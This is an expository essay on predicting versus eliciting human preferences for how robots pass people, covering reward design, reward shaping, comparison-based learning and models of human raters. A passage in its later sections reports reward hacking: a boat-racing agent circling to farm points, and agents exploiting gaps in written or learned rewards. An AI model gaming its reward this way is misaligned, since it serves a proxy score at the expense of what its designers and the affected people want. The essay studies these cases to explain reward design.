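# Can human preferences for robot navigation be predicted, or do people have to be asked?

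## Robot navigation and the kinds of feedback people give on it

Social navigation is robot movement among people, judged by their comfort and understanding as well as by whether the robot reaches its destination. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its own goals while the experience of others nearby "is not degraded or is even enhanced". Arrival is easy to measure, but a robot learning how to pass people also needs some signal of whether they minded, which is harder to measure.

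In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) studied a delivery robot for apartment buildings in Toyota Woven City, a test town near Mount Fuji. The robot is 65 centimetres wide, moves at 0.4 metres per second, and regularly meets residents walking towards it. The researchers compared four ways of passing a person in a mock-up hallway: keeping a constant speed along one side, stopping once the person is within 1.2 metres, slowing down at that distance, or driving down the middle and changing lane while the person is still eight metres away. Forty-two company employees walked the hallway and rated every encounter on seven-point scales for safety, smoothness and politeness.

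When the robot and a person approached head-on, participants rated the early lane change safer and smoother than constant speed, slowing down or stopping, with average ratings a little above 5. They also rated it more polite than constant speed and slowing down, but not significantly more polite than stopping. At a blind corner, many participants barely noticed a difference between the patterns, and those who did disagreed about which they liked. In interviews, one participant said "I kind of prefer no change", while another felt more secure when the robot visibly responded. Walking times did not differ significantly between the four patterns in either setting, so measuring them would not have shown which pattern people preferred.

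So something other than arrival or speed has to determine which way of passing is better. It could be a rule the designer wrote beforehand, like the 1.2 metres, which came from research on the distances people prefer to keep. It could also be the judgment of the people in the hallway, or a model trained on answers that people in hallways gave earlier.

### How a robot learns from a score

A policy is the rule by which a robot or simulated agent chooses its next action from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and error, the agent observes, acts and receives a number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions which tend to lead to higher rewards become more likely, and the cycle repeats. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes the aim as finding the policy π with the largest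 expected sum of rewards:

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action the policy picks in it, R is the reward function, and E is an average over everything that might happen along the way. Because the total reward matters, a step that earns less reward now, such as swinging wide of a pedestrian, can still be right if it leads to more reward later. Factors that the reward function leaves out have no effect on training.

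A sparse reward comes only at the goal or on rare events. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, trained agents in a maze where finding a treasure earns 10 points and every step loses 1 point. The penalty is the same whichever way the agent turns, so only the treasure reward indicates which way to go, and an agent that has never found the treasure has almost nothing to learn from. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) reports that a reward given only on reaching the goal or colliding was also too sparse to guide exploration.

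A dense reward scores every step. *Think before Go* (2026) uses one for an agent that has to reach a place shown in an image. The reward is mostly the distance gained, so a step that brings the agent 0.25 metres closer to the goal scores 0.25, minus a small time penalty. The agent also gets a sparse bonus of 5 points for getting within a metre of the goal, and 5 more for also facing the right way.

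Rewarding intermediate steps can mislead an agent. Murphy's example is a soccer agent that earns points for touching the ball and learns to touch it, let go and touch it again instead of trying to win. A known fix is to give every situation s a potential Φ(s) and make the bonus for moving from s to s′ equal to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount on later rewards. The agent then loses whatever it gained by touching the ball when it lets go, and the policy that was best under the original reward stays best. (The distance term above has this form, with minus the distance as the potential and no discount.) But the guarantee covers only the goal the designer wrote down, so if the designer left out pedestrians, shaping the reward this way won't correct the omission.

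### Scores and comparisons

People can supply the signal themselves through scalar feedback, a single number for how good the current behaviour is. This feedback can be coarse or fine. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had people sort crates in a virtual workshop and give a robot thumbs up or thumbs down for the distance it kept from others. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), uses a rating from 1 to 10 for a whole stretch of behaviour. Zhang and colleagues let the rater hover a mouse over a window, so that every step gets a value.

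In a pairwise comparison, a person says only which of two stretches of behaviour is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed raters two clips, each one to two seconds long. Raters picked one, called them equal or declined to compare, taking three to five seconds on average. In navigation, *CHOP* (2026) has people choose between the path a robot took and other paths it could have taken.

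Christiano and colleagues found that, in some tasks, people could make comparisons more easily than give absolute scores. Comparisons also help when a rater's standards drift, because a 6 in the first minute may not mean the same as a 6 in the tenth. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) turns scalar feedback into comparisons within a short time window, before the rater's standards have had much time to change. However, a comparison doesn't show whether either option is acceptable. A rater who dislikes both ways of passing can only pick the less bad one, but could show that dislike by scoring them 2 and 3 out of 10.

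To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs a link between rewards, which are numbers, and choices, which are not. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If clip A has total reward r_A and clip B has total reward r_B, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose the early lane change has reward 1.2 and stopping has reward 0.5. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32, exp(0.5) is about 1.65, and 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.65) is about 0.67, so people should choose the lane change in about two comparisons out of three. Only the gap of 0.7 matters, so rewards of 11.2 and 10.5 would give the same answer.

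Training estimates the rewards from the raters' choices. The algorithm starts with guessed rewards, calculates how probable they make the choices the raters actually made, and adjusts them to make those choices more probable. There are two common ways to allow for raters' mistakes. Metz and colleagues multiply the rewards by a coefficient β that represents how reliably the rater picks the better clip. In the example, β = 2 raises the probability from 0.67 to 0.80, and β = 0 lowers it to 0.5. Christiano and colleagues instead assume that the rater answers at random a tenth of the time. This lowers the example's probability only from 0.67 to 0.65, but it caps the probability at 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

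The formula produces the same rewards whether one rater wavers and picks the lane change two times in three, or two thirds of a building's residents always want the lane change and one third never do. The pooled answers look the same in both cases. If the robot always changes lane in the corridor, the wavering rater loses little, but the same third of the residents get the wrong behaviour every day.

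### Where the signal comes from

Heuristic feedback replaces people's judgements with a score computed by a rule that a designer wrote in advance. In the treasure maze, Zhang and colleagues' rule rewards the agent for exploring while the treasure is out of view and for moving closer once it is in view. *APPLE* (2021) scores a robot by its speed in the direction of the goal. An acknowledged flaw of this rule is that it still rewards driving fast when the robot leaves an open space for a narrow exit, even though a person would expect it to slow down.

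A scripted teacher is a program that imitates a person giving feedback by consulting a known reward function, sometimes with errors added. The one Christiano and colleagues used always chose the clip with the higher true reward. Scripted teachers cost little to run and can label more data than people could reasonably be asked to; Metz and colleagues worked with datasets of 10,000 labelled segments. Because no person gives feedback in these experiments, they can show that an algorithm recovers a reward function somebody has already written, but not what people would have wanted.

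Real feedback comes from people who watch or meet the robot, whether live, on video or in virtual reality. It can be quick to collect. For *CueLearner* (2025), the researchers themselves gave 500 labels in under 40 minutes, less than five seconds each, which was enough to start off a policy that later steered a four-legged robot through obstacle courses. But those labels only recorded whether the robot should turn left, right or neither way. Judgements of comfort are likely to take longer, because the rater may have to experience the encounter first. In the study by Shiba and colleagues, each participant walked the hallway nine times.

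A learned feedback model is trained on people's judgements to predict how they would judge new behaviour. Researchers call it a reward model when they use it to train a policy. Zhang and colleagues fitted a neural network to ten minutes of live feedback from each rater. The network then supplied the feedback for ten more minutes of training. If the labels come from a scripted teacher instead of people, the model learns to imitate the script.

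### What "predicting" a preference can mean

The claim that preferences are predictable can mean four things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

Predicting a preference may mean knowing it before asking anyone. That would have been hard for the lane-changing robot. In a pilot with ten people, Shiba and colleagues found that stopping for the person generally did worst. The sideways move worked at eight metres, felt uncomfortably close at six and confused some people at ten. A designer who started from a personal space of a metre or two would have had little reason to choose eight metres. More room is not always better, either. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) summarises earlier hallway studies in which very close passes invaded personal space, but very wide detours looked inefficient.

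Predicting a preference may mean using other people's answers to work out what a new person will want. The 42 employees' answers make a lane change a reasonable guess for the next resident the robot meets head-on, but they are almost no help in predicting what the next resident will want at a blind corner.

Predicting preferences may also mean predicting how people will judge behaviour unlike any they have judged before. Ratings of a robot that stops, slows or changes lane are little help in predicting how people will judge the same robot with a warning light or a voice. This problem is hard to avoid during training, because a policy that is still learning keeps producing behaviour that nobody has rated. Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training, or the policy would exploit weaknesses in the learned reward.

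Finally, predicting preferences may mean knowing what the same person will say later. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers pass a robot in a hallway five times each. The robot kept to one speed for each volunteer, slower for 16 of them and faster for the other 16. Average comfort on a five-point scale was 3.84 on the first pass and 3.81 on the last, but ratings fell from 4.25 to 3.81 with the slower robot and rose from 3.44 to 3.81 with the faster one. Neither trend was statistically significant, though with groups this small a real one could easily go undetected. When a robot is learning, a rater's standard may shift with how well the robot is behaving overall at the time (policy-dependent feedback). This study cannot rule that out, because its robot was not learning.

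The same study shows that a formula can fit people's answers without predicting any of them. Jafari and colleagues combined speed, distances, path curvature and projected time to collision into one score that classifies encounters as comfortable or uncomfortable. The score was somewhat informative, since the odds that a person reported comfort were 3.67 times higher when it classified the encounter as comfortable than when it did not. But it matched people's answers in only 96 of 145 trials, and calling every encounter comfortable would have matched them in 95. The researchers also acknowledge that they set the score's weights by looking at those same trials.

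A model that succeeds on one of these questions may fail on another. For example, it could accurately predict a new resident's rating of the lane change but fail to predict people's ratings when the robot is first given a voice.

### Known goals and wanted manner

Feedback on navigation serves two purposes that are easily confused. Metz and colleagues write that human feedback helps when a reward is difficult to specify and when human knowledge can make training more efficient.

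In the treasure maze, everyone knows what success is, and the rater's feedback helps the agent reach it sooner. Zhang and colleagues measure the benefit by success rate, which rose by up to 30% over the same kind of training without human help. *Maximizing BCI Human Feedback using Active Learning* (2020) likewise uses feedback to speed up a robot's learning when the goal is a fixed pillar and the reward is sparse. In work like this, anything else that gets the agent to the goal faster can replace the human. Zhang and colleagues even treat their expert-written heuristic, which has no noise or delay, as an upper bound on what their raters could achieve.

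In the apartment hallway, the goal of delivering the parcel is also clear, but the designer does not know how the residents want the robot to move. Their judgement is therefore what has to be measured, and a rule can at best match it. People can still be wrong about other things. Some participants in the study by Shiba and colleagues felt that the lane change let them walk more efficiently, but timing them showed no such gain. There is no similar independent measure of whether the robot seemed polite.

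Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, build a similar division into the reward itself:

reward = (1 − w) × task terms + w × behaviour terms

The task terms help the robot learn to do its job, and the behaviour terms cover qualities like smooth motion and low energy use. If the behaviour terms weigh heavily from the start, a robot can score well by standing still and never learn the task. Training on the task terms first and adding the others later raised a mobile robot's success rate from 52.4% to 65.8% on average. This method makes training less sensitive to w, but somebody still has to choose w and write the behaviour terms. The people in the building have to judge how much delay a smoother pass is worth, and their answer depends on the errand. Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot carrying an emergency drug to a doctor,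 where politeness matters less than getting there. So an experiment in which a written rule trains the better treasure hunter is weak evidence about how a robot should pass someone in a hallway.

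## The view that preferences can be written down in advance

A rule that a designer writes in advance scores every step of a robot's run immediately, and it gives the same run the same score every time. Francis and colleagues count low cost and repeatability among the reasons for comparing navigation software by formula. Surveys take time and money, small ones can give results that others can't reproduce, and the more feedback researchers ask for, the more they disturb the encounter they want to measure. Some trials can't include people at all. For example, when engineers switch off part of a robot's software to see what it contributes, they may be unable to guarantee the safety of someone walking towards the robot.

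People can also read a written rule and dispute it. Residents who think a robot comes too close can look up the distance in its settings and ask for a larger one, and an engineer can check whether the robot keeps to the set distance. A neural network trained on ratings has no such setting.

Some limits should hold whatever else is at stake, and a rule can enforce them. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, define social navigation as choosing the path that minimises

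c(path) + λ × c_social(path, predicted paths of others)

on condition that the robot never overlaps with an obstacle or with the predicted position of a person. Here c covers the robot's own concerns, such as time and smoothness, c_social covers matters like personal space, and λ is a weight. Collisions stand outside the sum, so no saving in time can make up for one. A robot that learned only from ratings would have to learn how bad a collision is from examples, and somebody would have to stage them.

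The limit is only as good as the robot's predictions, and it can also stop the robot from moving at all. If a planner is very unsure where each person will go, it may find no path that it counts as safe, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Ignoring how people react can cause problems too. Mavrogiannis and colleagues explain that robots that treat people simply as moving obstacles tend to block their way, or to surprise a person into a sidestep that the robot fails to predict, so that both dodge back and forth. RHINO and MINERVA, two museum guide robots of the late 1990s, treated visitors this way and still served thousands of tour requests. The formula's social term is supposed to prevent the blocking and dodging, but Mavrogiannis and colleagues deliberately leave it undefined because researchers are still working out what belongs in it.

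### Distances, forces and costs

Many designers have defined the social term using distances. Edward Hall, the American anthropologist who coined the word proxemics in 1963 for the study of how people use space, divided the area around a person into four zones. *Socially reactive navigation models for mobile robots in dynamic environments* (2023) lists the zones as roboticists use them: intimate space up to 0.45 metres, personal space from there to 1.2 metres, social space to 3.6 metres, and public space beyond. Hall thought that asking people about these habits would reveal little, because people are hardly more aware of them than of their tone of voice. If he was right, measuring the distances people keep may reveal more than a questionnaire would.

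Hall's exact distances are less reliable than the idea behind them. He worked with a small group of middle-class professionals from the eastern United States, and the distance people prefer to keep from a stranger varies between countries, from under 90 centimetres in Argentina to over 120 in Romania. The zone is also not always modelled as a circle. *Socially reactive navigation models for mobile robots in dynamic environments* summarises later findings that people care more about the space in front of them, which makes the zone egg-shaped, and that it may be smaller on a person's dominant side. *Efficient and Robust Pedestrian Detection using Deep Learning for Human-Aware Navigation* (2016) uses a stretched zone for someone walking and a round one for someone standing, because with the stretched zone a robot could pass too close behind a standing person. A robot also has to enter the zone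 to hand someone an object. A designer can add a rule for each of these cases, but only after thinking of it.

Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, went beyond distances and wrote an equation for how people walk. They grant that human behaviour may be unpredictable in complex situations. But walkers meet the same few situations every day and react almost automatically, so Helbing and Molnár class pedestrian motion as "well predictable". Their model treats a walker as if forces were acting on them:

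change in intended velocity = (v⁰e − v)/τ + repulsion from people + repulsion from walls + attractions + chance variation

The first term pulls the walker's current velocity v back towards the desired speed v⁰ in the direction e of the destination, within a time of about τ. In the simulations τ is 0.5 seconds and the average desired speed is 1.34 metres per second, so a walker who is standing still starts off with an acceleration of 1.34/0.5, or 2.68 m/s². Repulsion fades exponentially with distance. With the published values, a stranger who stands still d metres ahead pushes the walker away with

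(2.1/0.3) × exp(−d/0.3) m/s²

The model's push is about 0.13 at 1.2 metres, the outer edge of Hall's personal zone, and 1.56 at 0.45 metres, the outer edge of his intimate zone. The push grows twelvefold between these distances, although the model has no zone boundaries. People outside the walker's field of view have half the effect.

These few terms reproduced patterns that nobody had written into them. Simulated crowds walking in opposite directions sorted themselves into lanes, about four on a walkway ten metres wide, and at a narrow door the two groups took turns. Observers had seen both in real crowds. This is good evidence that a short formula can capture how people move, but weaker evidence about what they like, since a person can step aside smoothly for a robot and still resent having to do it. Helbing and Molnár assumed that discomfort grows as a stranger comes closer, and compared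 only the resulting movement with observation.

To use such ideas in a robot, developers often turn them into costs on a map. The planner divides the floor into cells, gives each cell a cost and looks for the cheapest route. As *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions* (2024) explains, the Robot Operating System, a common software toolkit, lets developers stack layers on this map, one for walls and another for people. The layer for people usually has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) bump of cost around each person:

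cost at distance d = A × exp(−d²/(2σ²))

If σ is 0.6 metres, the cost is 61% of its peak A at 0.6 metres and 14% at 1.2 metres. The planner in *Human-Aware Navigation Planner for Diverse Human-Robot Contexts* (2021) adds a second cost, half a bump behind the person, where they can't see the robot, and sets both costs to zero beyond three metres. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (2023) lists planners with simpler rules. Some keep the robot out of a circle around each person, and others slow it down as it gets closer.

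### A rule still needs a weight

Suppose a robot can take one of two paths past a person. Path A takes 8 seconds, 2 of them inside the person's 1.2-metre zone. Path B takes 11 seconds and stays outside. If the cost is the travel time plus w for every second inside the zone, then

cost of A = 8 + 2w
cost of B = 11

The two paths have equal totals at w = 1.5. With w = 1, path A's total is 10 and the robot takes it. With w = 2, its total is 12 and the robot goes round. The weight sets how many seconds of delay one second of intrusion is worth. Hall's zones don't give its value, because they only mark where the intrusion begins, and timing the paths doesn't give it either.

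The weight at which the ranking flips also depends on where the designer draws the boundary. If the zone ends at 0.9 metres and path A spends only one second inside it, the costs become 8 + w and 11, and the ranking flips at w = 3 instead. Francis and colleagues recommend reporting space compliance, a measure based on how much of a run the robot spends closer to a person than some threshold. With a threshold of half a metre, it is called personal space compliance, although Hall's personal zone extends to 1.2 metres. So path A could have no violations by the half-metre standard but be in violation for a quarter of the run by Hall's.

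A designer can avoid choosing w by forbidding the zone, which amounts to an infinite weight. The robot then always takes path B if there is one. In a corridor two metres wide, a person walking down the middle leaves a metre on either side, so a robot that must stay 1.2 metres away can't pass. People squeeze past each other in such places without offence, and Francis and colleagues accept that a robot may have to be "less polite" there too. They say how best to weight several measures is still an open problem, and suggest that the weights might have to change even along a single path.

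A defender of written rules can reply that they at least make the weight visible. Any robot that chooses between path A and path B behaves as if it had some w, and a designer who writes w down lets others dispute it. That is an advantage, but the value of w still has to come from the people the robot passed, since only they know how unpleasant those two seconds were. A correlation between distance and people's ratings would not be enough to set w, because it would show that people rate closer passes worse but not how much delay is worth accepting to avoid them.

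### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Rules are easier to defend when everyone agrees on the goal and the designer only wants the robot to learn faster, although a hint can backfire, as with the soccer agent that keeps touching the ball. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle on a short road. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for every step forward. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain points forever by going forward and back. Similarly, in 1998 the researchers Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

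Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the fix for the soccer agent works in general. If the added reward F is a difference of potentials, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then the same policies are best with and without F. Φ can be any function of the situation, even a poor guess, though without discounting it must be zero once the task is over. They also proved that any other added reward may make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. For the bicycle, a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal adds 3 points for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did without the added reward.

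The proof starts from Q(s, a), the most total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Adding F changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the ranking of the actions, including which is best, stays the same. Klassen points out that the same subtraction applies to the value of any policy, so policies that were nearly best stay nearly best.

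This gives a designer a good reason to prefer heuristics when the goal is known. The ideal potential is the value of each situation under the best policy, and a rough estimate of that is often easy to write. In a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, the designer can use minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. An agent eight cells away should need about ten steps, so its estimated value is −10. A bonus for approaching a visible treasure, as in the expert-written reward of the maze experiments, can take the same form. A bad estimate may slow learning, but it doesn't change the best policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* mention a result by Wiewiora that starting the agent's own value estimates at Φ has the same advantages, so the potential works as a head start. A person's hints about the treasure could change the best policy, because their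 praise may not cancel out when the agent goes round in circles.

The theorem is much less useful to a designer who wants the robot to be polite. Suppose Φ is −w inside a person's zone and 0 outside. Without discounting, the robot loses w on entering the zone and gets it back on leaving. Both paths in the earlier example start and end outside, so the added reward totals zero on each, and path A keeps its three-second advantage. Any other potential also leaves that advantage unchanged, because the total added reward depends only on where a path starts and ends, which is the same for both. The earlier penalty of w per second did change the ranking, because it can't be written as a difference of potentials.

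### Writing a rule for the rater

Instead of writing down good behaviour, a designer can try to write down how a person judges it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, did this to test algorithms that learn from pairwise comparisons. Using people for every test would have been too slow, but scripted teachers like the one Christiano and colleagues used never made mistakes. Lee and colleagues wanted one with human failings. Their program takes two clips and goes through four steps:

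1. If both clips have a total reward below a threshold δ_skip, it discards the pair, like a rater who sees nothing worth choosing.
2. If the totals differ by less than δ_equal, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it picks clip i over clip j with the probability given below.
4. With probability ε, it reverses its answer, like a rater who presses the wrong button.

P(i over j) = exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r_i,t) / [exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r_i,t) + exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r_j,t)]

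This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reliability coefficient β and a new factor, γ, which represents short memory and is separate from the agent's own discounting. H is the number of steps in a clip, and r_i,t is the true reward at step t of clip i. At γ = 1, every step counts equally. At γ = 0.9, the first step of a 50-step clip has less than 1% of the last step's weight, and the final ten steps carry about 65% of the total. Such a teacher will penalize a robot less for crowding someone early in the clip than for doing so near the end.

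Lee and colleagues built six teachers from this program. The Oracle makes no errors, and each of the others has one failing. Stoc has β = 1, Mistake has ε = 0.1, Myopic has γ = 0.9, and Skip and Equal have a threshold above zero. Stoc rarely errs when one clip is much better, while Mistake errs one time in ten however large the difference. For Skip and Equal, the threshold is a tenth of the total reward the current policy gets on average over a stretch as long as the clip. The threshold rises as the agent improves, so Skip will discard clips late in training that it would have compared at the start. This is a simple form of policy-dependent feedback, though the designers chose the figure of a tenth rather than measuring it in people.

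The researchers tested two learning algorithms on four simulated tasks, two of walking and two of moving objects with a robot arm. Both algorithms did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal raters, and often did badly with Mistake and Stoc. On the harder walking task, ties and skipped pairs helped more than a perfect answer to every question. Anyone collecting labels from real people should expect wrong answers to do damage, and should let raters say when they can't decide.

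But a scripted teacher needs the true reward before errors can be added to its answers. In the two-path example, with minus the cost as the reward and β = 1, a teacher with w = 2 prefers path B with probability 0.73, and a teacher with w = 1 prefers it with probability 0.27. More noise moves both probabilities closer to a half and less noise moves them further away, but no setting of β turns one teacher into the other. The designer can program a rater's unreliability in detail, but has to get the rater's preferences from another source.

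### Measuring how people differ from the script

Unlike Lee and colleagues, who chose the flaws and settings of their simulated teachers themselves, Huang, Aronson and Short (2024) looked to human behavior for the settings in *Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs*. They reviewed 18 papers on robots that learn from feedback. Thirteen used simulated teachers, mostly perfect ones, and eleven acknowledged that people behave differently. Huang and colleagues used these differences to build a model with five dimensions for feedback that praises or criticizes single actions.

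| Dimension | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of actions that receive feedback |
| Delay | Average time from the start of the latest action to the feedback |
| Accuracy | Share of actions that receive correct feedback: praise for the best action, criticism for any other |
| Bias | ½ + ½ × (share of actions praised − share of actions that were the best available) |
| Strictness | ½ × (average rank of praised actions + average of 1 − rank for criticised actions), where the best action has rank 1 and the worst 0 |

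If a robot picks the best action 40% of the time and a teacher praises the robot 60% of the time, the bias is 0.6, which is slightly generous. The strictness formula works less well, because it can give the same score to a teacher most people would call strict and one they would call lenient. If there are five possible actions and the robot tries each equally often, a teacher who praises only the best and criticises the other four gets a strictness of 0.81. A teacher who praises four and criticises only the worst also gets 0.81.

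Huang and colleagues tested whether the dimensions matter by varying them one at a time in a simulated teacher, which gave feedback to an agent learning to drive a taxi around a small grid. The agent learned more slowly when feedback was less frequent, later or less accurate. It did worse as the teacher became more lenient, and eventually could not learn the task at all. Bias made little difference unless the teacher gave only praise.

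They then measured the feedback that 22 people gave a robot arm as it tried to put a cup over a small rolling robot. About half gave no feedback on some actions, everyone took some time to respond, and about nine in ten leaned slightly towards praise. Afterwards the participants moved sliders to make a simulated teacher behave as they thought they had. Their settings for bias correlated with their actual feedback (0.63), but the researchers found no significant relationship for delay, strictness or accuracy. Seven participants believed that they had responded almost instantly. So a designer who wants realistic settings has to record people giving feedback rather than rely on their descriptions of themselves. A rule for the rater may save time later, but people still have to be involved at the start.

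The model also gives each person one fixed value per dimension. One participant described tolerating failed catches at first and then criticising more to push the robot to catch faster, which a fixed strictness can't represent. Huang and colleagues also didn't test whether an algorithm developed with these more humanlike teachers works better with people.

The definition of accuracy also limits where the model applies. The researchers judged feedback correct or incorrect by comparing each action with the choice of a fully trained agent, which is reasonable when the task is to catch something with a cup. But no agent has already been trained in the best way to pass a resident in the apartment hallway, so under this definition a resident's thumbs down is neither accurate nor inaccurate until somebody supplies a w.

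## The view that people have to be asked

In the two-path example, a written rule still needed someone to say how much delay a wider pass is worth. The argument for asking people goes further and has four premises. Designers can't list in advance all the situations a robot will meet. A rule leaves out things that people care about, and an agent that maximises the rule's score will exploit whatever is missing. People want different things, so no single rule suits everyone. And people's feedback depends on how well the robot has been doing as well as on its latest action, so feedback is not a fixed function of the situation and the action. If the last premise is right, it is a problem for many learned models as well as for written rules, because those models predict feedback from the situation and the action alone.

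### Situations nobody listed

Hayes and Marge (2020), in *Towards Preference Learning for Autonomous Ground Robot Navigation Tasks*, describe a robot that explores an unfamiliar building while a remote user tells it where to go. "Go to the doorway" leaves open where the robot should stop and which way it should face. The right choice depends on the room, what the user has said before and the user's own preferences. Hayes and Marge argue that users cannot list the right actions for every environment beforehand, especially for unfamiliar ones. They plan to have the robot learn from what the user says next, so that "No, robot do X" counts against its last action and "Yes, robot do Y next" counts in favour of it. The paper describes work in progress without results, so it supports the premise only by argument.

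Researchers who study robots among pedestrians share this worry. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, says that good navigation depends on how well the reward function captures every scenario the robot will face. *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that a perfect hand-made reward would require a model of all the ways people and robots interact. The robot in that paper instead learns from expert demonstrations how to share a narrow crossing with a person.

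A defender of written rules can answer that a formula doesn't need a list of situations. The social force model calculates a repulsive force for any distance and any number of people, including in corridors that Helbing and Molnár never considered. The designer only has to list the considerations that matter, and there are far fewer of those than there are situations.

Designers can also have a language model write the reward function. In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) had a model propose reward functions as code, tested them in simulated crowds, and let the model revise the best ones. When the simulated pedestrians' behaviour was randomised, the resulting robot reached its goal in 93.2% of runs and collided in 4.5%, compared with 89.4% and 7.9% for a robot trained on a hand-designed reward. But it intruded on people's space more, scoring 7.71 against the other robot's 4.18 on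 a measure where lower is better. This may be partly because the first stage of the search ranks runs by success, progress and collisions. Automated search can try far more reward functions than a person could, but somebody still has to choose what the search measures.

### What a rule leaves out

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers. In one, researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game and used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there knocking them over. Although it caught fire and crashed into other boats, it scored 20% higher on average than human players. The score had worked well enough for people, who knew the aim was to win the race.

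Flaws like this can be visible before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) took nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and compared the total reward for driving well but crashing halfway to the destination with the total for staying parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. For example, if a car earned 1 point per metre and lost 100 for a collision, it would have 4,900 points after crashing at five kilometres, while a parked car would have none.

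They also calculated how much risk each function accepts. Suppose a completed trip is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −900. If the car completes the trip with probability p, driving beats parking when

100p − 900(1 − p) > 0

which means when p is above 0.9. This reward function would therefore approve of a car that crashes on one trip in eleven. None of the nine published functions required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

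A car that earns reward for progress but not for its passengers' comfort may accelerate and brake harshly. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang, 2021) models this kind of problem mathematically, with limited resources and a reward that covers only some of the things a person values. Under certain conditions, an agent that optimises such a reward indefinitely makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad, because it keeps improving what the reward covers by sacrificing what it leaves out. A delivery robot is less dangerous because its motors limit how much comfort it can sacrifice for speed.

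The obvious reply is that whatever a formula leaves out can be added to it. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) adds a term to the robot's reward that encourages it to yield when someone crosses its path. The term rises from 0 towards 1 as the nearest pedestrian moves from the edge of a zone around the robot towards its centre. The reward also includes quite a fine judgement about blame, since it penalises a collision most when the pedestrian was visible ahead and the robot kept going, and less when the robot had no chance to yield.

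But someone has to notice the omission first. In the survey by Knox and colleagues, all eight research teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. They trained a car, watched it and adjusted the reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed driving rewards over four rounds. So a rule "written in advance" often contains the judgements of someone who watched the robot, though that person is usually an engineer and not a resident. In Zhuang's model, too, letting the person update the reward over time can lead to better outcomes. The premise about omissions therefore supports asking people now and then, for as long as they keep finding faults, but not asking them about every action. It also isn't a reason to trust a learned reward more than a written one, because Christiano and colleagues found that agents exploit gaps in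 learned rewards too.

### One rule for people who want different things

Hayes and Marge imagine two people using the same exploring robot. One wants quick decisions, so the robot should go to the spot with the best view of the room, take one picture and move on. The other wants several pictures from different angles before deciding what to do. If the robot had one fixed style, at least one of them would have to keep correcting it.

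Different wishes don't require different rules, however. Knox and colleagues point out that a single reward function could take the context as an input, including whose interests are at stake. In the two-path example, the designer would keep the formula but replace w with a separate value for each person, which somebody would have to find out.

How much asking is justified depends on the setting. An operator who works with one robot for weeks can reasonably spend a few minutes telling it what they like, but a delivery robot needs a default for visitors who pass it only once. A robot's choice can also affect several people at once, as when it passes two residents and can take only one path. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents and regulators among the people with a stake in how a car drives. Asking all of them would show what each one wants but not how much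 weight each should get.

### Feedback that depends on the robot's progress

Suppose a robot that used to collide with people stops a metre away from someone in a corridor, who is relieved and gives it +1. Later, after the robot has learned to pass people smoothly, it stops a metre away from the same person in the same corridor. The person gives it −1, because it could have gone past. A model given only the situation and the action has to predict the same number m both times. The squared error, (1 − m)² + (−1 − m)², is smallest at m = 0, so the model learns to predict 0, which wrongly implies that the person didn't care on either occasion whether the robot stopped.

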